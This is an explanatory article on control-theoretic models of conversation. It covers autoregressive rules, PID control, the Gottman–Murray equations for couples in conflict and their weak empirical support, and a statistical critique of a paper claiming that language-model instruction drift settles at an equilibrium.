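# Control-theoretic models of stability and escalation in dialogue with language models

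## What feedback, set points and damping mean for a conversation

Control theory is the engineering study of how a system can hold a quantity near a chosen value despite disturbances. Thermostats and cruise control are the usual examples. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers used its vocabulary to describe long conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write of conversations that drift and then settle, of calm replies that damp a user's anger, or of a chatbot and a user who drive each other deeper into a false belief. Such descriptions can be loose comparisons or exact, testable claims. Telling the two apart takes a few ideas and some school algebra.

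The central idea is feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a standard control textbook, defines it as two or more systems influencing each other. The loop is closed when the influence runs in a circle, and open when something breaks the circle. A conversation is a closed loop because each message responds to the one before, but that alone is very little help in predicting whether it will settle down or escalate.

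### The transcript as memory

A chat model writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text that are each about three quarters of an English word. It keeps no memory of its own between replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that the interface is stateless by default, so their software sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, likewise calls each request "independent and stateless" and has developers append the model's last output to the next input. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it. The earlier text still goes into the model, and when developers chain responses this way, OpenAI bills them for all the earlier tokens again at each turn.

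Each of the model's outputs becomes part of its next input. If its second reply was curt, the model reads that reply again before writing its third, along with whatever the user said about it. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so an experimenter can plant a hostile or off-topic reply in the history and see what the model does next.

The history cannot grow forever, because each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens that a single request can hold. In long conversations the software may have to cut or condense older text, and how it does so can change the result. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the output of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, back into it for 30 steps and injected foreign text during the run. He sorted the outputs into clusters of similar text and checked whether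 a run that the injection had pushed out of its original cluster was still outside it at the end. When the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters, an injection of 400 tokens had this lasting effect in about 36% of runs. When it kept the whole history, with the same model, the figure was around 50% for 400 tokens and 75–80% for 1,500. With the shorter memory, the software had usually deleted the injected text before the final measurement, so some of the apparent recovery in such a loop is due to that deletion.

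### A rule with one variable

To say that a conversation returns to anything, a researcher first has to choose a number to follow from turn to turn. This is the state variable. It might be a score from 0 to 100 for how distressed the user sounds. The simplest useful rule for how such a score moves is:

x(t+1) = c + φ·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the score at turn t, c is a constant amount that each turn adds, and φ (phi) is the share of the current score that carries over. The noise represents everything else that affects the score. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). Its equilibrium is the value at which the score does not change on average. Solving x = c + φx for x gives an equilibrium of c/(1−φ), as derived in Penn State's course page *Time Series Basics*. With c = 20 and φ = 0.5, the equilibrium is 40.

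Suppose that bad news lifts the score from 40 to 50, a disturbance of 10 units. The rule gives 20 + 25 = 45 for the next turn, so 5 units remain. In general each turn multiplies the departure from equilibrium by φ. Leaving out the noise, four values of φ give four quite different conversations:

| φ | At first | 1 turn later | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
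| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

The upset fades if φ = 0.5, but if φ = 1.1 it grows by a tenth every turn, and the original 10 units become 26 after ten turns. This is the simplest form of escalation. If φ is negative, the score jumps to the other side of the equilibrium each turn, as when a heated message gets a cold reply. These swings die out at φ = −0.5 and grow at φ = −1.2. The score settles only if φ lies between −1 and 1. At exactly 1, a disturbance neither fades nor grows, and the formula for the equilibrium divides by zero.

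Damping makes a disturbance or a swing die away, and in this rule it is stronger the closer φ is to zero. Weak damping is hard to see in a short conversation. With φ = 0.9, the score returns to equilibrium so slowly that 12% of the disturbance remains after 20 turns.

Another difficulty with real scores is that most scales have a maximum. If the maximum is 100, a score with φ = 1.1 climbs to 100 and stays there. On a graph this plateau can look like an equilibrium, although only the limit of the scale stops the score from rising further.

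The second is noise. Even without a disturbance the score varies, and it varies more when φ is large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the score's standard deviation is 5.8 when φ = 0.5 and 11.5 when φ = 0.9, so in the second case a departure of 10 units is not unusual. Noise also produces apparent returns, because an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one even if the turns are independent. *Drift No More?* (2025), a study of how far models' replies diverge over a conversation, uses a common test for a restoring force, meaning a pull back towards equilibrium that strengthens with distance. It plots the change from one turn to the next against the current level and treats a downward slope as evidence of such a force. Under the one-variable rule that slope equals φ − 1. It is −0.5 when φ = 0.5, but a steeper −1 when φ = 0 and each score is independent of the last.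 A downward slope is therefore good evidence that a score stays within bounds, but much weaker evidence that anything pushes it back.

A conversation also has two speakers who react to each other. Two people who would each calm down alone may still escalate together, and a 1990s model of married couples gives the exact condition under which this happens.

### Corrections that go too far

Nothing in the rule so far aims at a value. A controller does. It compares the score with a target r, and the difference between target and score is the error. Suppose the controller corrects a fraction k of the error each turn:

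x(t+1) = x(t) + k·(r − x(t))

The fraction k is the controller's gain, the size of its response relative to the error. The feedback is negative because every correction pushes against the error. Each turn multiplies the error by 1 − k. If the score starts 10 units too high and k = 0.5, the successive errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the score returns smoothly to the target. With k = 1.5, they are 10, −5, 2.5 and −1.25. Each correction overshoots, carrying the score past the target, but the swings shrink. With k = 2.5, they are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75. Each correction is in the right direction but so large that the error grows.

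Negative feedback therefore does not guarantee stability. Hartz (2019) shows the same thing in the MIT lecture *Analyzing System Behavior*, using a robot that drives towards a wall and has to stop at a set distance. Its speed is proportional to the remaining error, so each step corrects a fixed multiple k of that error. If k is below 1, the robot approaches smoothly. If k is between 1 and 2, it swings back and forth before settling, and if k is above 2, it never settles. It settles fastest at k = 1, when a single step removes the whole error.

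Delay makes matters worse. If the robot's sensor reports the distance one step late, k = 1 makes the distance cycle endlessly through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0. The best fraction falls to a quarter, and even then the robot settles more slowly than it could without the delay. A monitor that scores a chatbot's reply only after the user has answered it would have the same problem. It might prompt the chatbot to be warmer after the coldness has passed, then to be more restrained once the warmth becomes excessive.

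Engineers usually use something more refined than a single fraction. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe the PID controller as by far the most common way of using feedback in engineering. Its output is the sum of three terms, each with its own gain. The proportional term pushes in proportion to the present error. The integral term pushes in proportion to the sum of past errors. The derivative term pushes in proportion to how fast the error is changing, and so responds to where the error is heading. For a conversation, which moves in turns, this becomes:

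correction = K_p·(error now) + K_i·(sum of errors so far) + K_d·(error now − error last turn)

A proportional controller alone can leave a conversation's score short of its target. The conversation with c = 20 and φ = 0.5 settles at 40 by itself. With a proportional controller that has a target of 20 and k = 0.5, it settles at 30, only halfway to the target, because at that level its own dynamics push the score up by 5 each turn and the controller pushes it down by 5. A higher gain shrinks the remaining error but can make the system unstable. In an example from Åström and Murray, raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the error from 50% to 17% of the requested change, but the system swings more, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable.

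The integral term solves this problem because its sum keeps growing as long as any error remains, but too much integral action brings the swings back. The derivative term damps them but also amplifies noise in the measurement, which is a concern if the measurement is another model's rating of someone's tone. In *Linear Feedback Control Systems for Iterative Prompt Optimization in Large Language Models*, Karn (2025) proposed a PID rule for rewriting prompts but reported no experiment. Others have since tried such rules on dialogues.

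### Equilibrium and set point

SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006), a teaching page for science courses, uses the standard picture of a stable equilibrium, a ball at the bottom of a bowl. If pushed, the ball rolls back, which corresponds to φ = 0.5. On top of an upturned bowl it would roll away (φ = 1.1), and on a flat surface it would stay wherever the push left it (φ = 1). The ball comes to rest at the bottom of the bowl because of gravity and the bowl's shape, and no target position is stored anywhere in the bowl.

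A thermostat has a set point (the temperature on the dial), a sensor that measures the room's temperature, and an actuator (the heater) that can change it. Fitzgerald and Bean (2018), in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, list similar requirements for the human body: a reference level, a means of sensing deviations from it, and a corrective process linked to that sensing. They checked whether blood calcium and glucose behave as if they had set points. The hormone PTH raises calcium. If each body kept calcium near its own set point, people with higher set points would need more PTH to maintain them, so calcium and PTH should rise together across a population. In the published data, people with more calcium tended to have less PTH. All ten correlations that Fitzgerald and Bean found, for calcium and for glucose, contradicted the set-point prediction.

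The evidence is limited. Two of the ten correlations were not statistically significant, and some groups had only 35 people. Fitzgerald and Bean also allow that a revised idea of a set point might survive. Their method carries over to dialogue. Observing that calcium stays steady would not have settled the question, so they also looked at the hormone that corrects it.

A steady level is not enough to show that a conversation has a target. The controller's rule, x + k·(r − x), can be rewritten as k·r + (1 − k)·x, which is the one-variable rule with c = k·r and φ = 1 − k. A controller with a target of 40 and k = 0.5 therefore produces exactly the same scores as a conversation with c = 20, φ = 0.5 and no target. Telling the two apart requires finding the part that measures and corrects, because no analysis of the scores alone can separate them.

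A dialogue might settle at an equilibrium that nobody chose. For example, a customer is angry about a refund. The chatbot's polite replies calm him a little, the missing refund annoys him again, and after several turns his irritation hovers at a middling level where the two effects cancel out. That level will fall if the refund arrives. The equilibria in *Drift No More?* may well be of this kind. When the researchers added reminders, the estimated level of divergence for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 20.4 to 17.6. We would expect such a shift if the equilibrium were a balance of influences and the reminders added another.

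A set point would require something like a separate program that scores each reply for hostility, compares the score with a limit and inserts an instruction whenever the score exceeds it. Anthropic already provides an actuator for this on its recent models by letting developers add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the instructions at the start.

A chatbot instructed at the start to stay calm is a harder case. The target is written in the transcript, which the model processes again at every turn. But the instruction is neither a sensor that measures the replies nor an actuator that changes them, so experiments are needed to determine whether the model also compares its replies with the target and corrects them.

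### What to ask of a claim about regulation

Even a clear return to an earlier state can be a response to the other speaker rather than self-correction. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports on a dialogue agent with an explicit emotional state, including a number for how positive or negative its mood is. The agent's 25-turn conversation included a hostile phase and a later reconciliation. With no or moderate inertia, the mood became positive again at about turn 14 in all five trials, but the reconciliation also began at turn 14. The mood followed the change in the other speaker's tone, and there is no sign that it would have recovered if the hostility had continued. With very high inertia, the mood did not recover by turn 25 in any trial.

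Testing whether a conversation returns after a disturbance also requires a comparison with undisturbed conversations. When Kaplanski ran the same prompt twice with no injection, the two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, only because the model picks its words partly at random. With injected text, the figure levelled off near 67%. Without the undisturbed pairs, he would have estimated the injection's effect at roughly twice its real size.

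Anyone who claims that a dialogue regulates itself or runs away should therefore identify the state variable, who or what measures it, and what pushes it back or further away. They should also say whether the measurement feeds back into the conversation or is used only in the researcher's analysis, and whether anyone disturbed the conversation and saw it return while the source of the disturbance was still present.

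## A model of couples in conflict, with set points and mutual influence

In the 1930s the anthropologist Gregory Bateson coined the word schismogenesis for relationships in which each side's behaviour provokes more of the other's. He called the pattern symmetrical when both sides do the same thing, as when one man's boasting makes his rival boast more. He called it complementary when they do opposite things, as when one person's assertiveness makes the other more submissive, which invites further assertiveness. From the 1950s, family therapists borrowed the language of feedback and began to treat a quarrel as something the whole family keeps going, rather than as one member's fault. In the 1990s the psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray wrote equations for a quarrelling couple and fitted them to recorded conversations.

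### Scoring an argument

Gottman's laboratory asked married couples to discuss a disagreement and filmed them, usually for 15 minutes. Trained observers coded each spouse's words, face and tone. Humour, affection and validation counted as positive, while contempt, belligerence and stonewalling counted as negative. The state variable is the positive score minus the negative score.

In the original version, from *Mathematics of marital conflict* by Cook, Tyson and colleagues (1995), each spouse has one score per turn at speech. Later versions cut the conversation into six-second windows, which gives 150 scores per spouse on a scale from −24 to 24. The turn-by-turn equations are:

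W(t+1) = a + r₁·W(t) + I_W(H(t))

H(t+1) = b + r₂·H(t) + I_H(W(t+1))

W and H are the wife's and husband's scores, and t counts exchanges, each consisting of her turn followed by his. She responds to his turn in the previous exchange, and he responds to hers in the same one. Without the last term, each equation is the one-variable rule from the previous section, with r in place of φ. Gottman and Murray call r emotional inertia, because a spouse with r close to 1 tends to stay in the same mood. The influence function, I, is how much the partner's latest score raises or lowers a spouse's next one.

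If the husband has no effect on the wife, her score settles at a/(1−r₁). Cook and colleagues call this her uninfluenced set point, but it is only an equilibrium, since the equations have no term that compares her score with it. The original procedure estimates a and r₁ from moments when the husband's preceding score was exactly zero, so the set point describes how she behaves after he has been neutral, not how she behaves on her own.

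Gottman and Murray tried two shapes for the influence function. One is a pair of straight lines that meet at zero, with separate slopes for a partner's negative and positive scores, since a spouse may react more strongly to hostility than to warmth. The other is a step function, in which a partner's score has no effect near zero but raises or lowers the spouse's score by a fixed amount once it passes a threshold.

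### When a disturbance grows

The condition for escalation is easiest to derive when influence is a single straight line. Suppose that each point of departure in the husband's score moves the wife's next score by s₁ points, and each point of departure in hers moves his by s₂. Let w and h be their departures from the joint equilibrium. Then:

w(t+1) = r₁·w(t) + s₁·h(t)

h(t+1) = r₂·h(t) + s₂·w(t+1)

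On the boundary between dying out and growing, a disturbance can stay exactly the same size, so w and h repeat from one exchange to the next. The first line then becomes (1−r₁)·w = s₁·h, and the second becomes (1−r₂)·h = s₂·w. Multiplying them and cancelling w·h gives s₁·s₂ = (1−r₁)(1−r₂). If both slopes are positive, a disturbance therefore dies out when:

s₁·s₂ < (1−r₁)(1−r₂)

If the husband's score rose by one point and stayed there, the wife's would eventually settle s₁/(1−r₁) points higher. A lasting one-point rise in her score would likewise raise his by s₂/(1−r₂) points. The condition requires the product of these two numbers to be less than 1, so that a change in one partner's score is smaller when it comes back to that partner through the other.

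With an inertia of 0.5 for both spouses, the right-hand side, which is the limit on the product of the slopes, is 0.25. Slopes of 0.4 have a product of 0.16, and a disturbance shrinks by about 13% per exchange. Slopes of 0.6 have a product of 0.36, and it grows by about 14%. Without the other's influence, either spouse would lose half of any upset per exchange, so the escalation comes from their interaction. Higher inertia can also make upsets grow. If the couple with slopes of 0.4 had an inertia of 0.7, the limit would fall to 0.09, below the product of their slopes.

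In the six-second version, each spouse responds to the other's previous window. The condition is the same, but the rates in both examples become 10%.

Both of Bateson's patterns fit the condition. Two positive slopes give symmetrical escalation. If the score measures something like assertiveness, two negative slopes give complementary escalation, because their product is also positive. If only one spouse influences the other, the product is zero and there is no mutual escalation, however strong that influence is.

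Estimated values can be far below the limit. In *Using Threshold Autoregressive Models to Study Dyadic Interactions* (2009), Hamaker, Zhang and van der Maas ran simulations with values that Cook and colleagues had reported for a couple of the "validating" type, in which each spouse's mood moves the other's in the same direction. The inertias were 0.14 and 0.37, and the slopes for a partner's negative scores were 0.28 and 0.31. The product of the slopes is 0.09 and the limit is 0.54, so the product would have to be about six times as large for the couple's bad moods to keep escalating.

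With a staircase, influence is constant between two thresholds, so small disturbances always fade, but a large one can carry the couple over a threshold and into another attractor. For a second simulation, Hamaker and colleagues chose parameter values similar to those of couples in Gottman's data whose marriages had proved stable. With these values, the equations have three stable equilibria: one near neutral, one with both spouses near 9 and one with both near −10. If both spouses fall to −4, they cross no threshold and drift back to neutral. But if both fall to −7, each lowers the other's next score by about 6 points. Even with values modelled on stable marriages, the couple then settles into hostility near −10 and doesn't recover by itself.

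### Stable equations and stable marriages

Gottman sorted couples into five types. He regarded validating, volatile and conflict-avoiding couples as stable, and hostile and hostile-detached couples as likely to separate. The results of Cook and colleagues suggested the hypothesis that unstable marriages have mismatched influence functions. For example, a husband might react to his wife's negativity while she barely reacts to his.

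The stability condition depends on the product of the two slopes, and a mismatch between them can lower that product, which favors stability. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while slopes of 0.8 and 0.2, which have the same sum, have a product of only 0.16. An unhappy couple whose marriage may end can still have conversations that are very stable in the mathematical sense, because they return reliably to the same unpleasant level.

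The work became famous for predicting divorce. According to Hamaker and colleagues, two studies found that the model's parameters, estimated from a 15-minute conversation, were related to whether couples were together and happy three to six years later. The Gottman Institute, which sells relationship courses, reports that a simpler measure, the totals of positive and negative emotion in the first three minutes, was enough to predict a marriage's outcome over six years. According to Joseph (2002), in the University of Washington article *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail*, Gottman and his colleague Robert Levenson could predict when couples would divorce as well as which ones.

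These are predictions only in a loose sense. *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002) concerns the 21 couples out of 79 who divorced over 14 years, and its abstract calls the model post hoc and puts "predict" in inverted commas. The researchers already knew the outcomes and looked for earlier measurements that matched them. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* says that no study in the field had forecast outcomes before they were known. It cites a 2001 paper in which Heyman and Slep criticised divorce research for lacking cross-validation, which means fitting a formula on some couples and testing it on others. Without this step, a formula can look accurate because it fits chance patterns in a small sample. High accuracy also means less when most couples stay together. In the sample of 79, predicting that no couple would divorce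 would have been right 73% of the time.

*Generalizability of Gottman and colleagues’ affective process models of couples’ relationship outcomes* followed a new sample of 85 young couples with at-risk backgrounds for about two and a half years. Several behaviours that Gottman's group had linked to divorce in 1998, including men's rejection of their partner's influence and women's harsh opening of a discussion, did not predict what happened to these couples. The study tested observed behaviours, not the parameters of the equations. Even successful predictions would not have confirmed the equations, because couples who are hostile on average may divorce more often whether or not each spouse's hostility raises the other's.

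### Looking for the partner's influence

To support the equations more directly, we need to know whether the partner's last score helps predict a spouse's next score beyond what the spouse's own last score predicts.

Hamaker and colleagues recognised that the Gottman–Murray model is a special case of a threshold autoregressive model, a one-variable rule whose constants switch when some quantity passes a threshold. Statisticians already had better methods for fitting such models. The original procedure estimated inertia only from moments when the partner scored zero, so it discarded most of the data. In simulated 15-minute conversations where the wife's true inertia was 0.14, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.33, so an estimate of −0.2 or 0.45 would not have been unusual. A method that used all the data reduced the standard deviation to 0.08. The original procedure also gave standard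 errors for the influence slopes that were about half their real size, which made influence look better established than it was. Gottman's group had used estimates this imprecise to compare couples who stayed together with couples who separated.

With the better method, Hamaker and colleagues analysed two couples and a pair of friends. Each pair had a neutral, a critical and a pleasant conversation. Observers scored each person every two seconds on a scale from −12 to 12. A step function described the partner's influence on all six people better than sloping lines did, and within a step the partner's exact score added nothing useful. Most steps were small, and the largest added 0.93 points to a person's next score when the partner scored above 7. One couple had two stable equilibria, but these were within about a point of each other.

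We should be careful with even these modest effects. The comparison did not include a model with no influence, and it pooled the three conversations. Both partners are likely to be more cheerful when planning a trip than when criticising each other, so one partner's high score in the pooled data can predict the other's simply because both are discussing the same topic.

A much larger analysis found almost no influence. In *Get Over It! A Multilevel Threshold Autoregressive Model for State-Dependent Affect Regulation* (2014), De Haan-Rietdijk, Gottman and colleagues reanalyzed Gottman's recordings of 129 newlywed couples. They estimated each spouse's inertia above and below that person's equilibrium, and a linear influence from the partner's previous six-second window. The average slope was 0.018 for husbands' influence on wives and 0.007 for wives' influence on husbands, and both 95% intervals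 included zero. These averages could have hidden couples with opposite patterns, so they also checked each couple. The interval excluded zero in about 13 couples for the husband's influence and about 8 for the wife's, compared with the six or so that chance alone might produce. They note that Madhyastha, Hamaker and Gottman had reached a similar result with the same recordings by fitting each couple separately and trying influence functions of several shapes.

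This is weak evidence for any single couple. In Hamaker and colleagues' simulations, estimates of a true slope of 0.28 had a standard deviation of 0.14 even with the improved method, so a real effect can easily go undetected in 15 minutes of talk. The average over 129 couples is far more precise. The upper ends of its intervals are 0.035 and 0.044, which rules out a typical slope of about 0.3.

The data showed inertia much more clearly. Spouses' average inertia was about 0.6 when they were below their equilibrium, which roughly meant when they were negative, and below 0.3 when they were above it. After two windows, or 12 seconds, about 36% of a bad mood remained but only 8% of a good one. Under the stability condition, higher inertia also lowers the slope needed for escalation. If both spouses had the same slope, it would have to exceed roughly 0.4 for them to escalate while negative, compared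 with 0.7 while positive. The average measured slopes were far below both thresholds.

This analysis would miss some kinds of influence. If a wife snaps back within the same six seconds, her reaction doesn't count as a response to the previous window. Nor would the analysis detect resentment that builds over several minutes. The spouses' equilibria did correlate, at 0.60, but that may reflect influence on some other timescale, or simply that similar people marry and then discuss the same sore subject.

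Mutual influence is also rare in *Emotional Interdependence and Well-Being in Close Relationships*, which tracked emotions in 50 couples. One partner's emotions predicted the other's in 18 couples, but the influence ran in both directions in only two. By the stability condition, only those two could have escalated together. The true number of couples with any influence may be lower than 18. The study examined positive and negative emotions in both partners, which implies eight possible effects per couple. At the usual 5% threshold, eight independent tests would find at least one effect in about a third of couples by chance, and the study found one in 36%.

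A reasonable objection to all these analyses is that they treat influence as constant. Johal and Ferrer (2024), in *Variation in emotion dynamics over time is associated with future relationship outcomes*, give the hypothetical example of a wife who at first plays down her own bad mood when her husband is low, but later begins to catch his. Her slope goes from negative to positive and averages close to zero. They fitted a model with changing slopes to up to 90 days of daily diaries from 148 couples. Some of the effects did change over time, and the amount of change was related to relationship quality and break-ups one to two years later. However, diaries measure influence from one day to the next, so they cannot show that spouses escalate each other's emotions from one turn of a conversation to the next.

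### Therapist and client

Several researchers have used the couples model to study psychotherapy, where the two speakers have different roles. Cipriano, Peluso and colleagues (2025), in *Applying affect coding and dynamical systems mathematical modeling*, scored six filmed sessions between the psychologist Alan Marlatt and Kevin, a man in his thirties who was trying to stop using crack cocaine. They kept Gottman's emotion codes and six-second windows. Their equations describe continuous change instead of separate exchanges, but still contain inertia, a constant and an influence function.

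In all six sessions the fitted model had an attractor at which the therapist was positive and the client negative. Cipriano and colleagues interpret this as a working state, in which the client struggles and the therapist supports him. They also describe an earlier study in which three therapists from different schools saw the same two clients, and the dynamics depended more on the client than on the therapist's school.

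Kevin's results illustrate the problem with calling an uninfluenced equilibrium a set point. His was 0.3 in the first session and dropped to −2.5 in the second, after he relapsed. It was −2.3 in the third session and rose to −0.9 in the fourth, although he had relapsed again in between. Marlatt's stayed between −0.8 and 0.3 throughout. Cipriano and colleagues found no significant differences between sessions and conclude that the parameters were stable, but tests on only six values per parameter can miss large changes. Kevin's equilibrium moved so much between sessions that it looks more like a summary of his circumstances at the time than a level he was regulating himself towards.

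The evidence that the two men influenced each other is also weak. Marlatt was neutral for 72% to 91% of each session, which left few moments for estimating how Kevin responded to anything else. The study did not compare the model with one in which neither man affected the other.

The repair term, which Gottman's group added to the model later, does resemble a controller. When the conversation becomes negative enough, the term switches on and pushes in the positive direction. Cipriano and colleagues could estimate it for Marlatt in four of the six sessions and for Kevin in two. Testing whether repair kept a session from deteriorating would require comparing similar moments with and without it.

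The form of the equations also limits the behaviour they can model. *Personality development in psychotherapy* points out that they allow a therapeutic relationship to settle at a stable point or to end with the client dropping out, depending on where it starts. They cannot produce chaos, meaning irregular behaviour in which tiny differences grow large. Some psychotherapy researchers consider chaos an important part of how clients change.

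### When one speaker is a language model

The stability condition can also be applied to a user and a chatbot, where it shows how far a developer could limit escalation by changing only the chatbot. Suppose the user and the chatbot each have an inertia of 0.5 and a slope of 0.6, so that hostility grows by 14% per exchange. Reducing the chatbot's slope to 0.4 lowers the product of the two slopes to 0.24, just under the limit of 0.25, and the hostility slowly fades. If the chatbot's tone did not depend on the user's, the product would be zero and the two could not escalate together, even if the user stayed as reactive as before.

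A chatbot's influence function is much easier to measure than a spouse's, because a couple cannot repeat the same argument a hundred times. With a language model, an experimenter can take one transcript, change only the user's last message, generate a hundred replies to each version and score them. The difference in scores between the versions is the influence of that message, since a shared topic or unrecorded mood cannot explain it. To measure inertia, the experimenter can replace the model's previous reply with a neutral one and see how much of the tone disappears from the next reply.

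The assumption that only the latest scores matter is more doubtful for dialogue with a language model than for couples. An insult from 20 turns ago may still be in the transcript and affect the reply directly. In an equation with only one step of memory, that lasting effect might show up as inertia. An experimenter could separate the two by editing messages at different distances from the end of the transcript.

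A chatbot's influence on a person is as hard to measure as the influence between spouses was in Gottman's laboratory. A simulated user can't provide the measurement, because its slope describes how another language model responds. Chat logs from real users can provide estimates of influence in both directions, as in a study of nineteen people discussed later, but it is again difficult to separate influence from the effect of a shared topic. A cleaner test would randomly vary the chatbot's tone and measure how people's next messages change.

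## Whether drift from instructions settles at a fixed level

A developer may tell a chatbot to answer in three formal bullet points, and after ten turns of friendly chat it may be writing loose paragraphs. *Drift No More?* argues that such drift levels off as a conversation gets longer, and that reminding the model of its goal lowers the level. Many people expect drift to keep growing, because each lapse stays in the transcript and later replies build on it. The paper states its claim as an equation and publishes the fitted numbers, so we can check whether the data show a restoring force toward that level.

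### Distance from a reference model

The state variable is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Before a language model picks its next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The KL divergence measures how far the tested model's probabilities, q, are from those of a reference model, p:

D = sum over all tokens of q·ln(q/p)

D is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no" and the tested model gives each a probability of 50%. If the reference gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. If it gives them 99.9% and 0.1%, D is 2.76. A few tokens to which the reference gives almost no probability can therefore account for most of the result.

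The reference is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation history as the tested model. The researchers use it as a stand-in for a model that sticks to the goal, not as the truth. The measure can't detect any drift that GPT-4.1 shares with the tested model. The size of the measurement error is also unclear. GPT-4.1 compared with itself should score zero, but the paper reports its self-divergence as below 0.05, about 0.7 and 1.8 in different places. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers matched the vocabularies of the different models, which divide text into tokens differently.

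The proposed rule for how the divergence moves is:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change from one turn to the next, η is noise of size at most ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero when there is none. A restoring force means g is negative above the equilibrium and positive below it. If g is linear, the equation is the one-variable rule from the first section, and g has slope φ − 1.

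The equation alone allows escalation, so whether drift settles depends on the measured slope of g. *Drift No More?* states that the divergence converges if g is monotone (always rising or always falling) and the noise is bounded. But a g that rises with D is also monotone and produces runaway growth. Even a falling g causes growing swings if its slope is steeper than −2.

### Rewriting a passage and playing a customer

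In the first experiment, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns. The rules required exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From turn 2, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first for a slightly more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, then for stronger departures. The experiment tested Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. In some runs, the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

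The paper illustrates the task with a passage on photosynthesis. LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeds a word limit at turns 2 and 3 and complies again after a reminder at turn 4. This can't be a record of a real run, because the printed replies are far shorter than the word counts the paper gives for them, and one of the last reply's bullet points is about the reminder instead of photosynthesis.

The second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shop orders and flights. The tested models played customers, each with a profile and a goal. In one example of drift, a customer disclosed his date of birth when he was not supposed to. The researchers kept the service agent's replies the same for every tested model. This removed one way that drift might cause more drift, because a customer who drifted could not change the agent's replies.

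Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence over all turns by 6% for Qwen, 7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 12% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The researchers also had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile. With the reminders, its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4, which amounts to gains of 16% to 27%.

These two results are not fully independent, because o1 was given GPT-4.1's reply to the same turn, labelled as the reference. Both therefore partly measure closeness to GPT-4.1. A third measure, similarity in meaning, fell slightly for two of the three models. Another table in the paper gives much lower divergences and higher ratings for apparently the same comparison, with a 31% reduction for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

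The researchers fixed the turns for the reminders in advance. In control theory this is called open-loop, because the divergence they calculated for their analysis had no effect on the conversation.

### What independent draws would look like

The main evidence for a restoring force is the first section's regression of the change in divergence on its current level, but independent scores also give a downward slope in this regression. The researchers ran it for GPT-4.1 and the two LLaMA models, with and without reminders. We calculated the following check ourselves from the paper's published figures.

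Suppose that the divergence at each turn is an independent draw with mean μ and variance σ². A high value now has no bearing on the next one, and nothing pulls it back. The covariance between the current value and the change is then:

Cov(D(t), D(t+1) − D(t)) = 0 − σ² = −σ²

The slope is this covariance divided by the variance of D(t), which gives −1. The change is a difference between two independent draws, so its variance is 2σ². R², the share of the variation in the change that the line accounts for, is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

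R² = (σ²)² / (σ² · 2σ²) = 1/2

The line crosses zero at μ, so the "equilibrium" is simply the average. With no dynamics at all, the regression should give a slope of −1 and an R² of 0.5. The fits for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders are almost exactly that:

| Model | Reminders | Slope | R² | Fitted equilibrium | Our 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.494 | 1.8 | −2.07 to 0.16 |
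| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 | −2.36 to −0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | −1.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 | −2.27 to 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | −1.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 | −2.87 to 0.86 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | −1.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 | −2.45 to −0.41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | −2.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 | −5.05 to 0.16 |

The intervals in the last column assume that each line was fitted to seven points. Eight turns give seven changes, and the paper's rank correlations are consistent with that number. With seven points and no ties, a rank correlation must be a multiple of 1/28, and all six published values are. For example, −0.321 is −9/28 and −0.893 is −25/28. Each line therefore seems to be fitted to either a single conversation or an average over several.

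All six intervals include −1, so none of the fits can be distinguished from independent draws. Four also include zero, the slope expected if the score has no tendency to return to a fixed level. The intervals are rough and probably overstate the restoring force, because short runs bias the slope downward. Even a random walk (φ = 1) tends to show a negative slope over eight turns. The researchers report that the slope stayed negative when they resampled the conversations, but independent draws would also produce that result.

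The paper also cites rank correlations below −0.7 as support for a restoring force. But two of the six correlations are −0.321 and −0.536, and independent draws would also give about −0.7.

The models may still be correcting themselves, since a controller with a gain of 1 would produce scores that look the same as independent draws. But a simpler explanation for the rewriting task is that the divergence at each turn mostly reflects what the user has just asked for. According to the paper, divergence shifted at turn 8 in all the models together, when the requests had become impossible to reconcile with the rules.

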